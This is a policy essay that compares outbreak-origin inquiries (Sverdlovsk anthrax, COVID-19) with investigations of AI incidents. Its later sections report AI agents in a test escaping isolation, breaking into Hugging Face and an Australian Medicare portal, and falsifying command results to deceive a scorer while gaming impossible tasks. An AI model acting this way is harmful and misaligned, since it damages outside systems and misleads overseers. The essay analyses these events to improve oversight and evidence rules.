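Russian journalists then did much of the early investigating. About a dozen investigative articles appeared in 1990 and 1991, according to a letter from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (1993) to the journal that published the first results from Meselson's team. Some quoted local doctors who doubted the meat story. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the region's Communist Party in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt.

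### Tissue, addresses and wind

Meselson's team spent 14 days in the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The local university had invited the team, but it interviewed no one inside Compound 19, the military microbiology site under suspicion.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from 42 of the victims they examined in 1979. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993), they and two members of the team reported damage typical of inhaled anthrax in the lymph nodes of the chest. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) states that all 42 victims had this damage, but only nine had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the gut. The gut was damaged in 39 of the 42, probably because bacteria had spread there through the blood, so a doctor who saw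 those lesions could have honestly suspected contaminated meat.

The rest of the evidence was geographic. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) started with a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and the pathologists' notes. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where the patients had worked and spent their time.

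The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations were in a strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April.

The city's airport had recorded the wind every three hours, and an American archive held the data. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. It came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of reports during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

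Contaminated meat could not easily explain why the victims' workplaces lay in a straight line that matched the wind direction on one day. The people who supplied the evidence also could not have coordinated it, because the farmers did not have the airport's records and the pathologists had no control over where the victims worked.

Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows how many spores it takes to kill a person. They also could not explain why no victim was younger than 24, what work Compound 19 was doing, or why the spores got out. Another explanation has since replaced the explosion reported in *Posev*. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of laboratory accidents, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not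 replace it.

With the pathologists' permission, preserved tissue from two victims went to the United States, according to Infection Control Today. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, published in 2016, reported no sign of genetic engineering, so the strain looked like a wild one even though it had escaped from a military plant.

Solving the case required more than scientific skill. The team could go door to door only thirteen years after the deaths, once the Soviet Union had collapsed. It also needed the samples that two pathologists had quietly kept. Grinberg said he had never discussed them with the security services, and Connor suggests the truth might have stayed hidden if the KGB had asked.

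### Recovered documents

Outsiders studying COVID-19 have had no equivalent of the 1992 visit, so they have relied on online or leaked material. The best-known group is DRASTIC, a loose group with about 30 core members that organised on Twitter from February 2020. Many members use pseudonyms, and the named ones include a mycologist and a data scientist.

In May 2020 a member found a master's thesis and a doctoral thesis about men who had fallen ill in 2012 after working among bat droppings in a mine in Mojiang, in the southern province of Yunnan. The theses suggested that a SARS-like virus had caused the illness. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had collected samples in the same mine, including the one that contained a close relative of the COVID-19 virus. In November 2020 its scientists reported that they had retested 13 blood samples from four of the patients and found no sign of COVID-19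 infection. They attributed the illness to a fungus.

The discovery filled in the history of a sample that the institute had described only briefly, but it was much weaker evidence about how the pandemic began. The virus from the mine shares 96.1 per cent of its genome with the COVID-19 virus. That leaves more than 1,000 differences across about 30,000 genetic letters, too many for it to be the direct source.

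DRASTIC members also traced when the institute's sample database went offline, but their most influential find was DEFUSE, EcoHealth Alliance's rejected 2018 application to the US Defense Department. EcoHealth requested $14.2 million for research that would include inserting human-specific furin cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. The argument that someone altered the COVID-19 virus centres on such a site.

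DEFUSE shows that scientists with ties to Wuhan had considered this kind of experiment, but not that anyone carried it out. It is useful to investigators mainly for identifying what to request, such as laboratory notebooks from 2018 and 2019 and any unpublished sequences the applicants planned to use.

A leaked copy also has to be authenticated. U.S. Right to Know later helped with this by obtaining drafts of the proposal under freedom-of-information law. SAGO's 2025 report to WHO attributes the proposal's release to that request and does not mention the leak.

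### Two readings of the market

The scientists who studied Wuhan's early cases faced a similar shortage of data. The 2021 joint report mapped where patients lived but did not give the coordinates. The biologist Michael Worobey and his colleagues extracted the positions from the maps, to within about 50 metres. Their paper, *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, covers 155 people who fell ill in December 2019.

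The median distance from these patients' homes to the Huanan market was 4.28 km, compared with 16.11 km for the population of Wuhan. The 120 patients with no known link to the market lived slightly closer to it than those with a known link. Worobey's team concluded that the virus had spread from the market into the surrounding streets. The team also found that swabs containing the virus were concentrated near stalls that sold live mammals.

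The main criticism concerns how doctors found the patients. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023) argues that officials suspected the market from the start and searched hardest around it, so cases would seem to cluster there no matter where the outbreak began. *Was Wuhan the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is another critique, written by more than 50 authors, most of whom work in China.

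Worobey's team had anticipated the objection that cases near the market might have been oversampled. It removed the patients who lived closest to the market one by one, and those remaining still lived unusually close to it after the team had removed 98 of the 155. A stricter test of whether the cases centred on the market failed after 38 removals. The clustering is therefore fairly robust to such oversampling, but it does not show how the virus reached the market.

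Jesse Bloom's reanalysis of the market swabs, by contrast, is evidence against a link between the virus and the wildlife stalls. He counted the fragments of viral and animal genetic material in each swab and checked whether the amounts rose and fell together. Fourteen swabs contained a large share of raccoon dog material. Thirteen of those had no trace of the virus, and the other had one viral fragment among roughly 200 million. Viral material was most strongly associated with material from fish, which do not catch the virus.

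Florence Débarre mainly objects that the swabs were taken late. Bloom replies in *Importance of quantifying the number of viral reads in metagenomic sequencing* that such a small amount of virus is a serious caveat for any map of "positive" samples, including the one Worobey's team relied on. His result weakens one argument for an animal source but is not evidence of a laboratory leak.

Better statistics are unlikely to resolve either dispute. One would require reading the hospital files to learn how doctors found each of the 120 unlinked patients, and the animals that could have settled the other are gone. Worobey's team had only patients' locations on a map, whereas Guillemin could ask a widow in Sverdlovsk where her husband had worked.

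### Parliaments, information requests and intelligence

Legislators, unlike scientists, can demand documents and testimony, but only within their own country. SAGO reviewed several reports from members of the US Congress and found no new evidence about the virus's origin. In 2024, after the same hearings, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee favoured a laboratory accident, while the Democratic members said that both a laboratory accident and a natural origin were plausible. The congressional reports are more useful as sources on American funding and oversight than on what happened in Wuhan.

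Freedom-of-information requests have a similar bias. They work only in countries with such laws, so the public has read thousands of American scientists' emails and almost none from their Chinese colleagues. Such searches will turn up more embarrassing material about the people whose records are open.

Intelligence agencies can collect information secretly, but they have not agreed either. The table shows how the published US assessments changed.

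| Date | Natural infection from an animal | Laboratory or research-related incident |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence |
| June 2023 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI, moderate confidence; Department of Energy, low confidence |
| January 2025 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI, moderate confidence; Department of Energy and CIA, low confidence |

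The last row comes from a memo that U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit. The government had at first blacked out the CIA's rating, which Hart (2026) quotes in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that strongly favours the laboratory theory. In US intelligence reports, low confidence generally means that the information is too thin or unreliable to support a firm conclusion. Many headlines gave the CIA's change of position more weight than a low-confidence rating supports.

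Counting agencies is also a poor way to weigh their views, because they share much of the same information. According to Hart, the Department of Energy said it relied on other agencies to collect intelligence. Three agencies that lean towards a laboratory origin may therefore not amount to three independent findings. Hart also reports that a memo from October 2023 listed "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps in the evidence.

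In June 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released more records and alleged that Anthony Fauci, former head of the US infectious diseases institute, had misled Congress. Çebi Demir notes in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026) that Fauci has repeatedly denied such accusations, that nobody had independently verified the documents, and that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

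### Errors and false accusations

Someone who wrongly accuses a person from a pseudonymous account can delete the posts, while the head of an official mission must answer for such a mistake. Some DRASTIC members attacked virologists personally on Twitter and falsely accused some of them of working for the Chinese Communist Party. Scientists also faced abuse from outside the group. In a 2021 survey by the journal *Nature*, 15 per cent of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 said they had received death threats, though the threats were not only about the virus's origin.

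Some theories identified a particular Wuhan researcher as the first person infected. SAGO's report to WHO cites a 2021 review reporting that this researcher tested negative for both the virus and antibodies in 2020. The review's source is a personal communication, so outsiders have to take the results on trust. An inquiry with official access could have settled the question by checking the original test results.

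SAGO also examined a submission from May 2025, based on a book by Haslam, that blamed named scientists in the United States, Singapore and China. SAGO found basic mistakes in it, such as the assumption that DEFUSE would have vaccinated bats with a live virus. The proposal described a protein vaccine that cannot spread, but few readers of such a book could spot the error.

Careful work can also expose people. If researchers can use a printed map to locate patients' homes to within 50 metres, so can anyone who wants to harass the patients. The joint report's maps were supposed to protect patients' privacy, but they may have protected it less well than an anonymous table of the data would have.

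Early mistakes also tend to persist after they have been corrected. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* still mentions the claim of 1,000 deaths in Sverdlovsk, alongside lower figures, and calls the true toll unknown.

### Rules for admitting outside evidence

SAGO accepted unsolicited emails and reports. It treated government reports with more caution than peer-reviewed papers because of possible political bias. It excluded DRASTIC's reports from its analysis, saying that they added no data and contained many speculations without scientific support.

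That may be a fair description of DRASTIC's theories, but it confuses a document with the opinions of the people who found it. An inquiry should ask separately whether a document is genuine, whether its contents are accurate and what they imply. DEFUSE could be genuine even if everything DRASTIC inferred from it were wrong. The quickest way to check would have been to ask the Defense Department for its own copy.

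Anyone should be able to submit material. The inquiry should record when it arrived, who sent it and how the sender got it, and take a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. It should then publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each submission, without naming people who need protection. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020, sets out similar practices for online evidence of war crimes.

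A gap in the chain of custody should reduce the weight given to evidence, but not exclude it. Abramova and Grinberg's samples had spent thirteen years outside any official system, and a strict custody rule would have excluded the best medical evidence in the case. The samples were convincing because an outside pathologist re-examined them and because the victims' names matched a government list that the two pathologists had not written.

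Researchers who publish a statistical analysis should supply their data and code, and the inquiry should ask a critic to rerun it. If the result depends on a record that only the host government holds, the inquiry should request that record and report the answer. A government can dismiss a general demand for "raw data" more easily than a specific request, such as one for the admission notes of 120 patients.

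Intelligence agencies will rarely publish their sources, but a few members of the inquiry with security clearance could read the underlying reports and tell the others how strong the evidence is. If an agency refuses even that, as the United States did when WHO asked for its data, the inquiry should use the agency's assessment only as a lead.

The inquiry should show the people it names the evidence before publication, give them time to answer and print their replies, so that nobody first learns from the published report that they are accused of starting a pandemic. It should also let witnesses submit material confidentially, because a laboratory technician or hospital doctor who has kept a sample may be taking as great a risk as the Sverdlovsk pathologists did.

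## How serious AI incidents are investigated now, and what evidence must be kept

In a serious AI incident, an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts on outside systems without authorisation. Investigators face some of the same problems as in a disputed outbreak. Like the host government, the developer holds most of the records, may be at fault, and usually has to consent before outsiders can investigate. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

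### Who noticed, and who told whom

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they reached the internet through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know which model the agents used, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

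OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

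OpenAI had seen earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

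### What OpenAI published

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The report covers the flaws the agents used, the two models involved, what the agents reached at Hugging Face (including 41 production servers and four private code repositories), OpenAI's response and its plans to prevent a repeat. In it, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but leaves its handling of such signals to a separate review.

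OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. American companies can often keep work done for their lawyers confidential, so the public may never see the findings.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

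Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July.

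OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, a worry similar to WHO's in Wuhan. The investigators say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

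The original plan was for a single two-day visit. The investigators kept asking for more data, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions, because it was unclear how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity |
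| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The data now covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the message board, and showed that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had assembled the earlier sets by searching for signs of the intrusion. The last set came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, similar to one the investigators had proposed. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have missed the falsified records.

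### What the investigators found and could not check

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but none of those METR examined tried to alert a human.

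The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Some therefore developed a way to run one command while appearing to have run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results falsified in this way. The falsifications METR found were obvious small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

METR also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators also used this model to read most of the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people. They acknowledge that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. Using a model involved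 in the incident to help investigate it was an unusual conflict of interest, and a model from another developer would have been better, if OpenAI had allowed one to see the data.

The inquiry did not verify OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, notes that they did not see the company's report before publication, but calls the inquiry an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum version blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access, required by law if necessary, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States.

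Both views are reasonable. OpenAI showed outsiders more than any law clearly required, including the agents' unedited reasoning. But the public still has only the company's account of why its staff let the tests continue after 27 June, which may be the most important question for preventing another incident.

### The evidence an investigator needs

| Evidence | What it can show | The Hugging Face case |
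|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the developer asked for and what the system produced | The instructions allowed only one intended method for each task |
| Tool calls | What the agent did | Agents falsified some of the results |
| Reasoning text | Why the agent did it | Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Exact model version and settings | Which system acted, and with which safeguards | The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for the public |
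| Monitor alerts | When the developer could have known | There was an alert two weeks before the attack |
| Network logs | Which outside systems the agent reached | METR could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems itself |
| Staff messages | Who knew, and what they decided | METR interviewed nine researchers, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope |
| Logs of the victim and other companies | What happened outside the developer's control | Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions |

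Investigators need several kinds of evidence because each can mislead on its own. Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline from logs that the agents had left on an outside service, and described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although some were also looking for solutions. The actions were the same in both accounts, but the remedy is different, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main motive that METR identified.

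An agent's written reasoning may leave out the real reasons for its choice, so investigators should compare that reasoning with the agent's actions.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three groups of causes for incidents: the system itself, its circumstances, and errors in how the agent understood its situation. The July attack had causes from all three groups. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, many of the model's tasks were impossible, and the model was wrong about the scorer. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools for investigators. Incident databases built on public reports rarely contain any of these.

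### Why rerunning the model is not enough

Loading the same model and giving it the same task rarely reproduces an incident. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, usually selecting each one with some deliberate randomness. Even with that randomness turned off, tiny differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can change a token, and every later step then starts from different text.

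Suppose a rerun has a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of departing from the original at each token. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Over 5 million tokens, a single agent would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of repeating the original exactly, and the July incident involved hundreds of agents reacting to one another. The environment has also changed, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have closed the security holes the agents used.

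Reruns can still show how often a model behaves in a certain way. If a model attacks an outside system in 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 37 per cent chance that it won't do so in 100 reruns. Investigators would need about 300 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attack at least once. So they need the original records to establish what happened, and a working copy of the model to judge how likely it is to happen again.

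### What the law requires now

The main laws on advanced AI models deal mostly with reporting.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Must it preserve evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | It must document incidents, but need not freeze the raw evidence |
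| EU code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily | The same, in more detail | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | It must keep the information it gathers about an incident for at least five years |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; the law only requires it to keep unredacted copies of certain published documents for five years |
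| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents, to the state | 72 hours | No general duty to preserve incident evidence |

The EU code has the most useful rule on retention, but it covers only information that the company has gathered, so it would not cover a log that the company overwrote before anyone looked at it. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring software, come closer to a duty to preserve evidence. Once those rules apply, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later study of an incident's causes. These rules would not cover a research model in a company's own tests.

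The definitions are also narrow. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Hugging Face attack did not cause. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but METR found that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this qualifies. A model breaking into another company's servers might therefore not be a reportable incident in California, where both METR and OpenAI are based.

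Under the EU code, the five-day period starts when a company learns that its model was involved, which for OpenAI was 20 July. But the duties the EU imposes apply to models on the European market, and it is debatable whether an internal research model qualifies.

General law fills some of the gap, because American courts expect companies to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. But that duty protects people who might sue, and does not give independent investigators a right to see the evidence.

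### A preservation duty, step by step

A duty to preserve evidence from AI incidents could include many of the measures proposed for outbreaks, such as cryptographic fingerprints and copies held by a third party. The main difference is that the AI system may be able to alter the evidence.

1. *Starting event.* The duty begins when a monitor, an employee or an outside victim reports that an AI system may have crossed a security boundary or acted on someone else's systems. Nobody has to establish harm first.
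2. *Automatic hold.* Software immediately stops routine deletion of the records in the table above, including staff messages, for the run in question and any connected to it. Releasing the hold requires a named person to sign a written reason.
3. *Copy before repair.* Responders can disconnect a machine at once, but they copy its disk before wiping it, unless waiting would put people in danger.
4. *Snapshot of the model.* The developer keeps the exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), along with the instructions, tools, randomness settings, safeguards and software used in the run.
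5. *Fingerprints.* The logging system sends fingerprints of new records to an outside body every few minutes, through a channel the agents cannot reach.
6. *Outside copy.* An independent custodian holds an encrypted copy of the logs. The developer and the custodian each hold part of the key.
7. *Duration.* The hold lapses after 30 days if the alert proves harmless. After a confirmed incident it lasts five years, or longer if an inquiry is still open.
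8. *Access.* An authorised investigator decides what to search for, can question the preserved model in a sealed environment, and can publish without the developer's approval. The developer may ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, and the investigator marks each one.

The July timeline shows that what an evidence hold preserves depends heavily on which event starts it. A hold that began on 27 June would have covered the agents' earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, but it told METR that the switch to a new server had erased the board's messages. Both statements can be true if the preserved storage still contains the messages, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

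A hold that began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, would also have come too late to guarantee that the July message board was unaltered. OpenAI copied the board that day, but agents had gained administrator control of the server on 19 July. METR thinks they probably did not alter the messages but cannot rule it out. Regular digital fingerprints of the records from 8 July onwards could have settled the question. They would not have exposed the falsified tool results, which were already false when the system recorded them. An investigator would have to find those by comparing the transcripts with network logs or with records from the other end of the connection.

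The alert sent to on-call staff under OpenAI's new response plan could also be a practical trigger for the evidence hold. The company's monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and staff should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but no outsider has tested that claim.

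### Objections to the duty

Storage is the weakest objection, at least for text. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens of about four characters each, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Even 50,000 such transcripts would need only about one terabyte, and a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would need two. Disk images and network recordings are larger, and companies run many experiments, so it matters that the first hold is short. The staff time needed to review alerts would probably be a bigger burden than storage.

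Privacy is a more serious concern when an incident involves the public. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a broad hold on records could preserve conversations they had asked the company to delete. The hold should cover only the accounts and agents connected to the alert, and investigators should see names only when they need them. Records of tests without real users may still contain the victim's secrets. OpenAI's agents copied Hugging Face credentials and private data, so any outside copy of their logs would contain some of that material. The victim should have time to replace its passwords before anyone else reads the files, and a say in who reads them.

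Developers will also object to releasing model weights, and reasonably so, because anyone who stole the weights of a model that had just broken into one company could use it to break into others. The developer should keep the weights and give the custodian only their fingerprint. Investigators could then check that they were querying the right model without holding a copy. OpenAI sensibly encrypted its research model, but it could have arranged supervised sessions for METR.

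The hardest objection to a preservation duty is legal liability. Companies that must preserve damaging evidence have a reason to create less of it, for example by recording less of a model's reasoning or by discussing problems in person. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard for what developers record. Governments could also borrow a rule from aviation. American courts cannot admit the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a damages suit, although the underlying facts remain available. A similar rule for AI would let engineers speak more freely to investigators, but a company that had harmed someone still could not hide its logs from a court.

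## Whether an international investigation body for AI incidents could be built

No treaty gives a country the right to see a developer's records after an AI agent has entered that country's systems, so a developer could preserve every log of an incident and still refuse to show them to a foreign government. Australia faced this problem in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. The breach did little damage and the company apologised, so an international investigator should find such cases relatively easy.

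### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, had an old website where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. On 18 June 2026, American time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

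The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests. They emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the breach. (The figure of 84 days combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later.

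| Australian date | Event | What Australia could demand |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Nothing, because nobody in Australia knew |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 10–15 September | OpenAI sends its email; Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | Its own server logs, but OpenAI's records only if the company agreed |
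| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches Australia | Answers from OpenAI, with no clear power to compel them |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | Testimony from people in Australia, but not from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in the United States |
| 10 November | The government announces new rules | Nothing more until parliament passes them |

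OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian police could have asked the United States for OpenAI's records under the two countries' legal assistance treaty, but only as part of a criminal matter. The police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

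The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to attend the hearing and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI told New South Wales about a later breach more quickly, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

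### Two parties investigating themselves

Most of what the public knows about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI. The Australian government has its own technical evidence, but it has reasons to be careful about what it publishes. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, and the prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after OpenAI's email. On 18 September a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

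Public statements about other websites are also hard to reconcile. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, including some non-public data, on at least five government websites. Both statements could be accurate if they cover different sites or different tests, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

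The government commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. In November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. An independent investigator could have examined both OpenAI's month of silence and the agency's slow response.

### How countries share an air accident investigation

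The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation requires a country to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on its territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the detailed rules in Annex 13 to the convention. National agencies conduct the investigations, and ICAO rarely investigates anything itself.

The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation but can delegate it to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. Representatives can visit the site, see all relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and attend the reading of the flight recorders. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights.

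The lead country should send the others a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. The other countries normally have 60 days to comment on the draft. The lead country then has to include the substance of their comments or, if they wish, attach the comments to the report.

The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately, and they can use cockpit recordings or witness statements only if a designated authority decides that the benefit of using them outweighs the harm to future investigations. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile but did not say who had fired it. Criminal investigators pursued that question, and a Dutch court convicted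 three men in 2022.

Annex 13 works less well when the country leading the investigation is also the suspect. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran led the inquiry, and six months passed before specialists in France read the flight recorders. Iran's final report blamed an error by an air defence crew, and Canada and Ukraine complained that the report did not properly explain how the error had happened.

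Under these rules, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach. The United States, as the developer's home country, could have sent a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. After a plane crash, the wreckage and flight recorders are usually in the country that leads the investigation, but the best evidence of what the agent did was in OpenAI's records. Annex 13 requires other countries to supply the relevant information available to them. An AI agreement would also have to require each government to obtain records from its companies. Without that requirement, Australia would have had little more than its own server logs to work from.

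### Starting an AI investigation

An outbreak produces patients, so doctors may notice it even if a government says nothing, but the victim of an AI agent may not notice anything. An international body would therefore have to rely partly on developers reporting their own incidents to start investigations, with penalties for those that do not. Employees and victims should also be able to report incidents.

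A good trigger for an investigation would be any case in which an agent reads non-public data or runs commands on a foreign system without permission, whether or not it causes damage. The amount of harm would be a poorer threshold. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, but an agent that can get around a password on a statistics server might do the same on a more important one. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions for a similar reason.

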